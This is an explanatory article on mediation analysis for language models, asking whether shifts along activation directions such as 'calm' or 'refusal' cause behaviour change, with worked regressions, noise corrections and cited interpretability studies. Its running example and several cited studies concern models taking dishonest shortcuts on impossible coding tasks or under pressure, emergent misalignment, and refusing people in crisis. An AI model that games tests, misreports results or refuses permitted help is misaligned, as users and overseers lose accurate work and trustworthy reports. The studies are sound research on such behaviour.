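# Mediation analysis of activation shifts and behaviour change in language models

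## What does it mean for an internal direction to mediate a change in behaviour?

Mediation analysis is a set of statistical and experimental methods for studying how a cause produces its effect. The analyst names a third quantity that might lie on the path between the two and estimates how much of the effect passes through it. Psychologists and epidemiologists developed these methods to study people, and researchers have since applied them to large language models. When a new prompt or a round of training changes both a model's behaviour and some measurement inside the model, researchers use mediation analysis to investigate whether the internal change caused the change in behaviour or merely accompanied it.

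Suppose a developer trains a chat model further on patient, unhurried conversations, then tests the old and new versions on the same 200 workplace scenarios. In one, a deadline is an hour away and the code still fails its tests. In another, a manager asks for a rosier sales figure. She runs each scenario many times and records how often the model takes a shortcut instead of dealing with the situation honestly. The new version takes fewer shortcuts and scores higher on an internal quantity she calls "calm", which is her label for a pattern in the model's activations and implies nothing about feelings. Did the training reduce shortcuts by raising calm?

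### Activations, directions and projections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the list, which is therefore a running total across the layers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its numbers at a given layer and token the activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on gpt-oss-20b, which has 2,880 activations per token at each layer.

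A list of 2,880 numbers is a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space which someone takes to stand for a concept. The usual way to find one is subtraction. The developer runs the old model on calm texts and on frantic texts, averages the activations within each group, and takes the difference between the two averages. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, built a direction for refusal this way, from harmful and harmless instructions. Scale the difference to length one and call it d. The projection of an activation h on d is then

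p = h · d = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

For example, if the direction is d = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is h = (2, 1), the projection is p = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the projection is still one number, which measures how far the activation lies along the direction.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), explains that the concepts people care about often don't line up with single entries in the list, the neurons. This is a reason to look at directions instead. Unlike a neuron, a direction does not come with the model. Somebody has to find it with outside tools and then name it, and the name can be wrong. In the survey's example, a model refuses a request, and the refusal could come from a concept of toxicity or only from something that tends to accompany toxicity, such as the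 mention of a particular demographic group. Similarly, a "calm" direction might actually track politeness or short sentences.

Further training changes the weights, the stored numbers that determine every layer's computation, so a vector taken from the old model may not mean the same in the new one. There is some evidence that its meaning can carry over. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the fullest test of this so far on one model family, reports that directions for four character traits, taken from copies of a model saved early in its initial training, still pushed the finished chat model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct towards those traits.

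"Fullest" in that last sentence is too strong, because I have no comparison of such tests to support it. The result covers only one model family and four traits, and it concerns pushing a trait rather than measuring it. Still, it makes one fixed direction, applied to both versions of the model, a reasonable place to start.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the developer's study, the further training is the treatment, the projection onto the calm direction is the mediator, and the share of runs that end in a shortcut is the outcome. Each scenario corresponds to a patient in a drug trial. Other studies use a prompt or an added vector as the treatment.

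The standard illustration is a drug trial from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001). The drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The total effect is the difference in recovery with and without the drug, whatever aspirin patients take. The direct effect is the difference the drug makes when each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is the change in recovery when the drug is withheld but each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. It is defined this way because holding aspirin fixed blocks the path through aspirin, but nothing can be held fixed to block the drug's direct path.

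Carried over to the developer's model, the definitions need four numbers. These are invented shortcut rates:

| | Calm at its old value | Calm at its new value |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 30% |
| New model | 22% | 15% |

Training cut the rate of shortcuts from 40% to 15%, a total effect of 25 points. Giving the old model the new model's level of calm lowers the rate by 10 points, which is the indirect effect. Training the model while holding calm at its old level lowers the rate by 18 points, which is the direct effect. These add up to 28 points rather than 25. Pearl showed that the two effects must sum to the total in linear systems, but language models are nonlinear. Here, the rise in calm lowers the rate by 10 points in the old model but only 7 in the new one, so an author could report from the same data that calm accounts for either 40% or 28% of the total effect.

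The mismatch can be much larger, as in Pearl's example of a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does not work. If aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the patient recovers when given the drug.

Two of the table's cells pair one model with the other model's activation along the calm direction, which never happens in an ordinary test run. Researchers can infer the results for those cells from existing data, or they can produce them by editing the model's activations.

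### Two traditions

Psychologists mostly inferred mediation from statistical patterns. In 1986, the social psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny set out a sequence of regressions that became the standard method. The researcher first checks that the treatment predicts the outcome, then that it predicts the mediator. The researcher then puts treatment and mediator into one regression to see whether the mediator still predicts the outcome while the treatment's coefficient shrinks. Because the researcher never manipulates the mediator, a confounder, something that influences both mediator and outcome, can produce the same pattern.

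*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a formal mediation analysis in which the treatment is the strength of a push along a confidence direction and the outcome is whether the model abstains from answering. The two candidate mediators are a shift of confidence from the abstain option to the concrete answers, and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. In this analysis, the direction is part of the treatment, and the mediators are downstream of it.

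The other tradition defines the effects by what would happen under an intervention, and its definition doesn't involve regression. James Robins and Sander Greenland developed the basis for this approach in epidemiology in 1992, and Pearl extended it. The effects are hard to measure in practice, because finding out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take on the drug requires treating that patient, who can then no longer be observed untreated.

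Anyone with access to a language model's internals can run the same sentence again under any condition. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used this to study gender bias in OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They gave the model openings such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability that the next word was "he" by the probability that it was "she". The ratio was about 0.14 for "nurse" and rose to about 13.1 when they replaced "nurse" with "man". They then kept "nurse" in the sentence but set a neuron, or a group of neurons, to the value it took in the "man" sentence. The resulting change in the ratio is the indirect effect. They did the same with attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, using other sentences and swapping "she" for "he". In the small version of GPT-2, changing ten of the 144 heads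 had the same effect as changing all of them together.

The procedure is still used, but this setup is dated. The model was GPT-2, which is tiny by present standards, the outcome was the relative odds of two continuations, and the mediators were components of the network rather than directions.

### Five claims that need different evidence

When a paper says that a direction "underlies" or "drives" a behaviour, it may mean any of the following, here in the developer's terms:

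1. The direction is readable: its projection separates calm text from frantic text, or predicts which runs will end in a shortcut.
2. It shifts under the treatment: in the same scenarios, the projection is higher after training.
3. Its shift varies with the behaviour change: shortcuts fell most in the scenarios where calm rose most.
4. Moving it moves the behaviour: if the developer raises the projection by hand, shortcuts become rarer.
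5. It carries the treatment's effect: part of the drop that training caused disappears when she holds calm at its old value.

In the grid-world agents of Okcu and colleagues, which choose among left, right, up and down, information about the choice could be read from activations, but editing the activations did not control the action. A readout trained on activations from late in the model's reasoning predicted how settled the choice was, with a rank correlation of 0.771 on unseen data. Adding a vector associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of the same size. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the readout measured how decided the model was, while the added vector was meant to change which action it took. Okcu and colleagues also caution that these edits' failure to control the action does not show that the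 model doesn't use the information.

A large internal shift does not always come with a large change in behaviour. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, coding tasks that no program can satisfy, then sent a follow-up message in one of eight tones. An urgent message moved the activations furthest from their state under a calm message (a distance of 41.0) and drew shortcut language in 3 of 20 runs. A message of pressure moved them least (24.1) but drew shortcut language in 11 of 20. However, the pressure message explicitly stated that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, which could have prompted the shortcut language for reasons unrelated to calm. Each tone's distance also runs along a different direction, and the comparison is across tones, not scenarios. The result is therefore a reason to be careful about inferring behaviour change from shift size, but it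 does not test the correlation across scenarios.

Usman then added the pressure direction to the activations. The probability of choosing a shortcut fell from 15.8% to 11.8% in the 0.8B model and rose from 51.8% to 58.7% in its 2B sibling. With only four test prompts, both results are weak evidence. Still, when a treatment shifts activations along a direction, adding that direction could make the behaviour either more or less likely.

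The hardest step is to show that a direction that can change the behaviour also carries the treatment's effect, and Goel and colleagues come closest to testing this. They studied how models respond to messages from people in crisis, which some models refuse to engage with. The treatment was a prompt containing a response protocol developed with clinicians. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results on three of the five claims. In both models, the refusal direction predicted which messages the model would refuse, the protocol lowered the projection onto that direction, and removing the direction made the model refuse far fewer ordinary harmful requests. Phi-4-mini's refusal rate on these fell from 95% to 12%, and Llama's fell from 87% to 2%.

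Goel and colleagues then took the average drop in projection that the protocol caused. They imposed it on the model without the protocol, and undid it in the model with the protocol. On one set of messages, which they had enriched with refusals, the refusal rates were:

| | No protocol | No protocol, drop imposed | Protocol, drop undone | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 35.3% | 15.2% | 10.5% | 1.7% |
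| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 14.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

These are the four cells of the developer's table, except that every message received the same average shift instead of its own. In Phi-4-mini, imposing the shift reproduced 20 points of the 34-point fall in refusals, and undoing it reversed 9. In Llama, undoing the shift brought no refusals back, and random shifts of equal size lowered refusal about as much as the real one did. Llama's refusal direction is therefore readable, shifts under the protocol and changes behaviour when removed, but there is no clear sign that it mediates the protocol's effect. The Phi-4-mini result is also imperfect, because on a second set of messages, undoing the shift raised refusals to 47.0%, above the 37.4% without any protocol, so the edit did more than restore the earlier state.

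Mediation is also specific to an outcome. Goel and colleagues scored the responses for risks such as inattention to the person's distress or inaccurate information. On the first set of messages, 44.7% of Phi-4-mini's responses had at least one such fault without the protocol and 2.9% with it. Undoing the shift brought back some refusals but raised the rate of faulty responses only to 3.7%. The refusal direction mediated part of the change in whether the model engaged, but almost none of the improvement in how well it did so.

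## How are the activation shift and the behaviour change measured, and how noisy are they?

For each of her 200 scenarios, the developer needs two numbers. Both subtract the old model's value from the new model's:

activation shift = p(new) − p(old)

behaviour change = y(new) − y(old)

Here p is the projection onto the calm direction and y is the share of runs that end in a shortcut. To measure p, she has to decide how to build the direction, at which token and on whose text to read the projection, and what units to use. For y, she needs a rule for what counts as a shortcut.

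### Building the direction

A simple difference between the average activations on calm and frantic texts also reflects any incidental difference between the texts, such as sentence length. More elaborate methods mostly try to exclude these incidental differences.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built directions for 171 emotion words, including "calm", in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their recipe has four steps:

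1. The model wrote short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all.
2. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then.
3. They averaged over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions.
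4. They removed from each vector the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text.

Because of the subtraction in step 3, a high calm projection means a text resembles a calm story more than it resembles an average emotional one. The developer's contrast between calm and frantic texts would give a different vector with the same name. The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so topic differences should largely cancel out.

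For step 4, the researchers ran neutral transcripts through the model and found the principal components of the activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. They took enough components (u₁, u₂ and so on) to cover half of the variance, then subtracted the part of each emotion vector v that lies along them:

v′ = v − (v · u₁)u₁ − (v · u₂)u₂ − …

This smoothed out some of the fluctuation from token to token, though the main findings held without it.

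Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, repeated the recipe on six versions of Google's Gemma 2. In all six, the main axis of variation among the 171 vectors matched human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.78. The vectors are therefore sensibly organised as a set, but this doesn't show that any individual vector measures the emotion it is named after. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises the possibility that a vector built from stories captures the situation that provokes an emotion rather than the emotion. Desperate characters tend to be short of time and options, as is the model in many of the developer's scenarios. Using the same story topics across emotions doesn't remove this problem, because the writer still has to give the character a reason to be desperate.

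Another method uses the model's own replies. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as "persona vectors", and Wu and Henriksson (2026) applied it to seven traits in *Persona Matters*. For a trait such as politeness, they used five system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) to elicit the trait and five to elicit its opposite. The model answered 20 questions under both kinds of prompt. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the answers, and they kept those that scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. They then averaged the activations over each reply and took the difference between the two groups.

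A story-based calm vector comes from text about calm characters, whereas a persona-based one comes from the model's own replies when prompted to be calm. The persona vector is closer to what the developer cares about, but it also reflects more of the behaviour she wants to explain.

The estimate from either recipe would change with a different sample of texts. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) tested this for 388 traits, using directions that each came from a single pair of fictional characters, one high and one low on the trait. Directions for the same trait from different pairs had a median correlation of 0.595, and a direction from one pair correlated at 0.747 with the average of the other four. Directions for different traits correlated at about zero. A single pair therefore gives a direction that is specific to its trait but noisy, and averaging over more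 pairs reduces the noise.

The measured shift also depends on the method used to find the direction, even on the same data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared questions that Qwen3-1.7B refused with questions it answered wrongly. The difference between the two groups' mean activations was 63° from the direction found by a probe, a classifier trained to separate the groups. An activation that moves one unit along the difference of means therefore moves only 0.45 units along the probe's direction.

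The measurement also depends on the layer. Sofroniew and colleagues took theirs about two-thirds of the way through the model, while Wu and Henriksson used the midpoint. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, measured the cosine similarity between 20 emotion vectors at four depths of a 24-layer model. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.96 a quarter of the way through, 0.36 at the midpoint, 0.41 at three-quarters and 0.93 at the end, so measuring "calm" at the first or last of those depths would give almost the same result as measuring "desperate".

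### Where to read the projection

Kazei read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the reading cannot be affected by what the model went on to write. Because the prompt is fixed, the reading is the same in every run of a scenario. It might help explain why one scenario produces more shortcuts than another, but it cannot explain why some runs of the same scenario end in a shortcut and others do not.

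This early reading carries information about the reply. On eight test prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues compared readings at two points with the average over the first 20 tokens of the reply. Readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, correlated with that average at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the punctuation mark that ends the user's message. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes a similar check across 32 combinations of model and concept. In 23 of them, a concept's reading at the start of the reply matched the same concept's reading over the reply's content better than it matched any other concept's.

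Averaging over the reply gives a less clear measurement. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) points out that activations during generation depend on a context that increasingly consists of the model's own writing. If the new model opens with "Let's take this step by step", the calm projection will probably be high on the tokens that follow, because the text is now calm. If those runs also contain fewer shortcuts, the projection may only reflect the tone of the answer.

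*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows how much of a probe's reading can come from visible text. Probes on models' activations seemed to predict which of their written conclusions were correct, but ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted this better. Under the stricter of two grading rules, the features scored 0.947 and the probe scored 0.818, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which readers can spot without examining activations.

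An early reading has a related weakness, because it may reflect only the wording of the question. Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers given only features of the prompt, such as its words, length and subject. When predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, the probe beat the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. When predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, its advantage was about 3 points or less, which was within the noise.

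In a long task, the last prompt token may also be too early to read the activations. The emotion representations that Sofroniew and colleagues found track the emotion relevant at the current token, and don't by themselves encode anyone's lasting state. If a coding agent decides to cheat after its fifth failed test, a reading from before the first attempt may have little bearing on that decision. The developer could read the activations just before the decision, but by then the model has written thousands of tokens. A sensible compromise is to report both readings and treat the later one as partly a measurement of behaviour.

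### Running both models on the same text

When the old and new models each write their own replies, the projection can differ because training changed the weights or because the models are now reading different text. The developer can separate the two by saving the replies and running each model over both sets. This is called teacher forcing: the researcher supplies the tokens and reads the activations, and the model doesn't choose what comes next. With invented numbers:

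| | Old model's replies | New model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Old model reading | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| New model reading | 2.5 | 3.4 |

If each model is run only on its own replies, calm rises from 2.0 to 3.4, a shift of 1.4. When measured on the old replies, the change in weights accounts for 0.5 of that shift and the change in text for the other 0.9. When measured on the new replies, the weights account for 0.8 and the text for 0.6. The split depends on which replies are held fixed, for the same reason that direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total.

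The same approach works when the treatment is a prompt. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a model write a response under a neutral system prompt, then ran that response through the model twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical in both runs, any difference in activations over its tokens had to come from the description of the speaker. Without this step, a prompt containing the word "calm" could raise the calm projection just as any other mention of calm would.

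Holding the text fixed also excludes the effects of training that come through the model's own earlier text. If a small rise in calm makes the first sentence of a reply calmer, and that sentence then makes the rest calmer, this feedback is part of how the training works. The identical-text shift is the right measure for showing that the weights changed how the model represents a given text, but it may understate the shift that occurs in use.

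The measured agreement between two models can depend heavily on whether the researcher subtracts the mean activation. Hollowell applied one fixed set of 171 emotion vectors to the base and chat-trained versions of Gemma 2 as both processed the same 500 neutral dialogues. For each version, he averaged the readings into a profile with one value per emotion. The two profiles had correlations above 0.99 at all three model sizes, but much of that agreement came from each model's average activation, which contributes to every reading. When he subtracted the average first, the correlation was still 0.95 in the largest model and 0.83 in the smallest, but it fell to −0.12 in the 9-billion-parameter model because of a few highly variable dimensions.

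Training can also shift activations on unrelated texts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of base and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of random text, and finds clues in the differences to what the training was for. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the same measurement but limits it to the first five tokens, where the trace is strongest. The developer should therefore also measure calm on unrelated texts, such as recipes and train timetables. If calm rises by 0.4 on those texts and by 0.5 in her workplace scenarios, most of the shift is a general offset that isn't specific to deadlines or dishonest managers.

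### Scaling by the size of the activations

A projection has no natural unit. If activations in one model are ten times as long as in another, their projections onto a direction will be ten times as large at the same angle.

Jeong's comparison of nine small models shows how much raw projection increases can differ between models. He added emotion vectors to the activations at similar relative strengths (0.02 to 0.03 of the activation's length) and measured how much the projection rose. Adding "calm" raised it by 17 in the base version of Llama-3.2 3B and by 2,733 in the chat version of Gemma-3 1B. The largest increase was 7,591, for "happy" in the base version of Gemma-3.

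Jeong attributes much of this spread to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions whatever the text. Unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in Gemma-3 and 0.69 in Llama-3.2. He tried dividing each rise by the remaining distance to perfect similarity, but this drove the models further apart. The scaling of the added vectors may also explain part of the spread. Jeong multiplied each vector by the length of the activations before adding it, so a model with longer activations gets a larger push in raw units. At a strength of 0.02, an activation of length 100 receives a push of 2 and one of length 10,000 receives a push of 200. Under either explanation, a rise of 7,591 in one model and 17 in another does not mean that the first has stronger emotion representations.

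Sofroniew and colleagues and Hollowell both report cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the activation's length. It can fall even when the projection stays the same. For example, an activation of length 100 with a calm projection of 5 has a cosine of 0.05. If training lengthens the activation to 125 through changes unrelated to calm, the cosine drops to 0.04 and calm seems to have fallen by a fifth. The alternative is to divide by a constant, such as the standard deviation of the old model's projections over a reference set of texts. Within one pair of models at one layer, dividing by a constant doesn't affect the correlation between activation shift and behaviour change, so the developer can use raw projections there and scale them only for comparisons between models or layers.

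### Measuring the behaviour

The shortcut rate in a scenario is an estimate from a limited number of runs. If the true rate is 30% and the developer makes 20 runs, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points. The behaviour change subtracts one such rate from another, and the errors combine:

√(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.14

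Even if training had no effect in this scenario, the two measured rates would differ by at least three runs (15 percentage points) nearly 40% of the time. Large differences can still be distinguished from this noise. Usman found 3 shortcuts in 20 runs under one tone and 11 in 20 under another, a difference of 40 points with a standard error of about 14. She would need four times as many runs to halve that error.

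Averaging over 200 scenarios shrinks the same run-to-run error to about 1 point, because errors in different scenarios tend to cancel. The developer can therefore know the average effect of her training quite precisely while knowing very little about its effect in any one scenario.

Runs of the same scenario resemble each other, so 200 scenarios with 20 runs each do not provide 4,000 independent observations. Adding runs does not show how a new scenario would turn out. Nadaf drew 50 answers to each of eight standard questions but used the question, not the answer, as the unit of analysis when testing for differences.

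Researchers also have to decide whether each run contains a shortcut, and they often use another language model for this. Kazei had Qwen3-1.7B grade its own 784 answers as correct, wrong or refused, then had Google's Deep Research grade them again with web search. Their agreement was κ = 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both had used the three labels in Qwen's proportions, they would have disagreed on roughly one answer in seven. Deep Research was consistently stricter.

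A judge's random mistakes make effects look smaller. Suppose the judge catches 90% of real shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. A true drop from 40% to 15% will then appear as a drop from 39% to about 18%, or 21 points instead of 25. Mistakes that depend on tone are more dangerous for a mediation study. If the judge is lenient towards answers that sound calm, a rise in calm will lower the measured shortcut rate even when the model cheats as often as before. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* gives an example of labels distorting a result in this way. Grading by keywords counted 15.7% of conclusions as correct and made the activation probes look about as good as the visible features. Two stronger judges accepted only 5.5%, and under their labels the probes did much worse than the visible features.

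Floors and ceilings can also hide changes in behaviour. If the old model never takes a shortcut in some scenario, training cannot lower the rate there, however much calm rises. Nadaf's untrained model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts on the standard questions, so only increases could be detected. His judge also tended to use only about ten of the values on its 100-point scale. With a cut-off at 30, the measured rate mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score.

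Nadaf's main measure was instead a log-probability margin. For each question he fixed one misaligned and one aligned answer, then subtracted the aligned answer's log-probability from the misaligned answer's. The margin involves no sampling, and it can change even when the model would never write either answer. But it doesn't directly measure behaviour. On identical code, Nadaf found that the first step of training pushed the margin further towards misalignment when the code came without an educational explanation. After full training, however, the models trained on the explained code gave slightly more misaligned answers, 4.5 to 8.0% against 1.8 to 5.2% for those trained on the unexplained code.

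### How noise shrinks a correlation

The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance across scenarios that reflects real differences. For the behaviour change, that is

reliability = variance of true changes / (variance of true changes + variance of noise)

With 20 runs per condition, the noise in each change has a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the true changes also have a standard deviation of about 14 points across scenarios, the reliability is 0.5, and it rises to 0.83 with 100 runs per condition.

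Changes are usually less reliable than the measurements they come from. If the old and new shortcut rates each have a reliability of 0.8, have equal variance across scenarios and correlate with each other at 0.6, the reliability of their difference is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Subtraction removes the variation the two rates share, which mostly reflects real differences between scenarios, and keeps the noise from both.

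Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, worked out in 1904 what this does to a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If the true correlation between activation shift and behaviour change is 0.6 and each measurement has a reliability of 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. Raising the number of runs to 100 increases this to 0.39, and also measuring the activation shift perfectly would increase it to 0.55. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence against mediation unless the paper also reports the reliability of both measurements.

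Repeated measurements make it possible to correct for the noise. *PRISM* (2026), a study of model judges, gives a method that multiplies results from different runs. When a noisy number is squared, its noise is squared too and never averages out. When two separate runs of the same measurement are multiplied, independent noise does average out, and only the reproducible part remains. Write Q(U, V) for the average product of U in one run and V in a different run, after centring both. The corrected correlation is then

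Q(U, V) / √(Q(U, U) × Q(V, V))

The correction becomes unstable when little of the variance is reproducible, because it then divides by a number close to zero. It also does not remove errors that repeat from run to run, so a judge that always favours calm prose will still appear reliable.

Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. This assumption fails when the projection is averaged over the same reply that receives the shortcut label, because a run that happens to turn frantic may raise one and lower the other. The observed correlation can then be too strong. The developer can avoid this by computing the activation shift from half of her runs and the behaviour change from the other half.

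### Directions built from the behaviour

Suppose the developer skips the calm and frantic texts. Instead, she takes the difference between the average activations of 100 runs that ended honestly and 100 that ended in a shortcut, and calls it "calm". Projecting the runs onto this direction will separate the two groups, but it would do so even if she had assigned the labels by coin toss. In 2,880 dimensions of independent noise, the difference of means between two random groups of 100 separates them by about 7.6 standard deviations on the runs used to compute it. Real activations vary together, so the spurious separation would be smaller but still present.

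Testing the direction on new scenarios solves this part of the problem. Kazei fitted each probe on four-fifths of the questions and scored it on the rest. But passing such a test shows only that the direction predicts shortcuts well, not that it represents "calm". It might track whether the model has already selected a shortcut. "Calm" would then appear to mediate almost the whole effect of training, because the developer had measured the outcome twice and treated one of the measurements as a mediator.

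Persona vectors can raise a milder form of this problem, because the recipe keeps only replies that a judge scored as showing the trait. If a later study uses a similar judge to score the same trait, part of any correlation between projection and behaviour will come from how the vector was made. Wu and Henriksson mostly avoid this by measuring the quality of school exam answers instead. Nadaf extracted his directions from the model before the harmful training, so the results of that training could not have shaped them. The directions were still close in meaning to the outcome, because the contrast between reckless and careful speakers resembles the contrast between misaligned and aligned answers.

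The developer can also compute a direction from the treatment, as the average difference between the new and old models' activations. If she projects activations from the same texts onto it, she is certain to find a shift, so the shift is not evidence that the training affected calm.

Choosing among many directions has a similar effect. If 171 independent directions had no relation to the behaviour change, the strongest of their correlations over 200 scenarios would still typically be about 0.2. Emotion vectors overlap, which lowers this figure somewhat, but trying several layers raises it. Kazei warns that picking the best of 29 layers makes gains of a point or two unreliable. The developer could choose the emotion and layer using 100 of her scenarios and report the correlation on the other 100, which removes the selection bias but makes the estimate noisier.

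## How is an indirect effect estimated from scenario data?

Once the developer has settled on a direction and a layer, she has a calm projection and a shortcut rate for every scenario under each model. The standard way to get an indirect effect out of such data uses three regressions. Let X be 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, and let M be the calm projection. To keep the signs positive, let Y be the share of runs that end honestly, so that a 20-point fall in shortcuts is a 20-point rise in Y. Then

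Y = i₁ + cX + error

M = i₂ + aX + error

Y = i₃ + c′X + bM + error

The i terms are constants. The coefficient c is the total effect of training on honesty, and a is the amount by which training raises calm. In the third equation, b is the change in honesty that goes with one extra unit of calm within the same model, and c′ is the direct effect, which is the effect of training on honesty at a given level of calm. The indirect effect is the product ab, because training raises calm by a and each extra unit of calm goes with a change of b in honesty.

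Substituting the second equation into the third gives

Y = (i₃ + b·i₂) + (c′ + ab)X + error

This has the same form as the first equation, so c = c′ + ab. When the developer fits all three equations by ordinary least squares to the same data, this identity holds exactly, and she can calculate the indirect effect as ab or as c − c′. The identity holds because the third equation gives calm the same slope in both models, whereas the slopes differed in the four-cell table of invented shortcut rates.

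Nothing in the algebra makes b a causal effect. If a confounder links calm to honesty, b includes that link too.

### How sure can she be of a product?

Newsom (2025) warns in a course handout that Baron and Kenny's stepwise tests tend to miss some true mediation, and recommends calculating the indirect effect and its confidence interval.

The oldest common way to do that is the Sobel test, which Michael Sobel published in 1982. It approximates the standard error of the product from the standard errors of its parts:

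SE(ab) = √(a² × SE(b)² + b² × SE(a)²)

Suppose a small pilot study gives a = 1.5 units with a standard error of 0.6, and b = 10 points per unit with a standard error of 4. The estimated indirect effect, ab, is 15 points, and its standard error is √(36 + 36) ≈ 8.5. If the estimate of ab followed a normal distribution, the 95% interval would run from about −1.6 to 31.6, so the developer could not rule out an indirect effect of zero.

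But the product of two normally distributed estimates is generally not normal. It has a long tail on one side, especially when the estimates are only a few standard errors from zero. In the pilot, each path is 2.5 standard errors above zero. The product is negative only when the paths have opposite signs, which happens in 1.2% of draws from two independent normal distributions with these means and standard errors. A 95% interval that leaves 2.5% in each tail is therefore entirely above zero. The Sobel test misses the effect because it uses a symmetric interval for a skewed distribution.

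Drawing pairs of values for a and b in this way and multiplying them gives a Monte Carlo interval. The alternative, the bootstrap, resamples the data instead of assuming that a and b are normally distributed. The developer draws a new dataset of the same size from her own, with replacement, so some observations can appear more than once and others not at all. She refits the regressions, multiplies the new a by the new b, and repeats the whole process at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the products is her interval. In a commentary on testing mediation, Meule notes that researchers now recommend either interval over the Sobel test.

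Because runs of one scenario resemble each other, she has to resample whole scenarios, not individual runs. If two runs of the same scenario correlate at 0.3, the variance of the average honesty rate is larger than for independent runs by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

so her 4,000 runs of each model are worth about 600 independent ones. A bootstrap over runs would treat them as 4,000 and make the interval for that average about 2.6 times too narrow. In a cluster bootstrap, each scenario she draws brings all its runs with it, under both models. The interval then answers the question she cares about, which is how much the estimate would move with a different set of 200 scenarios.

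### When the outcome is yes or no

A single run either ends honestly or it doesn't. Researchers who analyse individual runs usually fit a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of the outcome, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = i₃ + c′X + bM

The identity c = c′ + ab now fails, and it can fail even when there is no mediation at all. Suppose training has no effect on calm, so a = 0. Half the scenarios are always low in calm and half are always high:

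| | Old model | New model | Odds of honesty multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-calm scenarios | 10% | 50% | 9 |
| High-calm scenarios | 50% | 90% | 9 |
| All scenarios | 30% | 70% | 5.4 |

The effect of training is c′ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 when the regression includes calm and c = ln 5.4 ≈ 1.69 when it doesn't. The two differ even though the product ab is zero, because averaging over unlike scenarios pulls the overall odds ratio towards 1. The coefficient on training therefore changes whenever the analyst adds a variable that predicts the outcome. An analyst who used c − c′ would report an indirect effect of about −0.5 when there is none.

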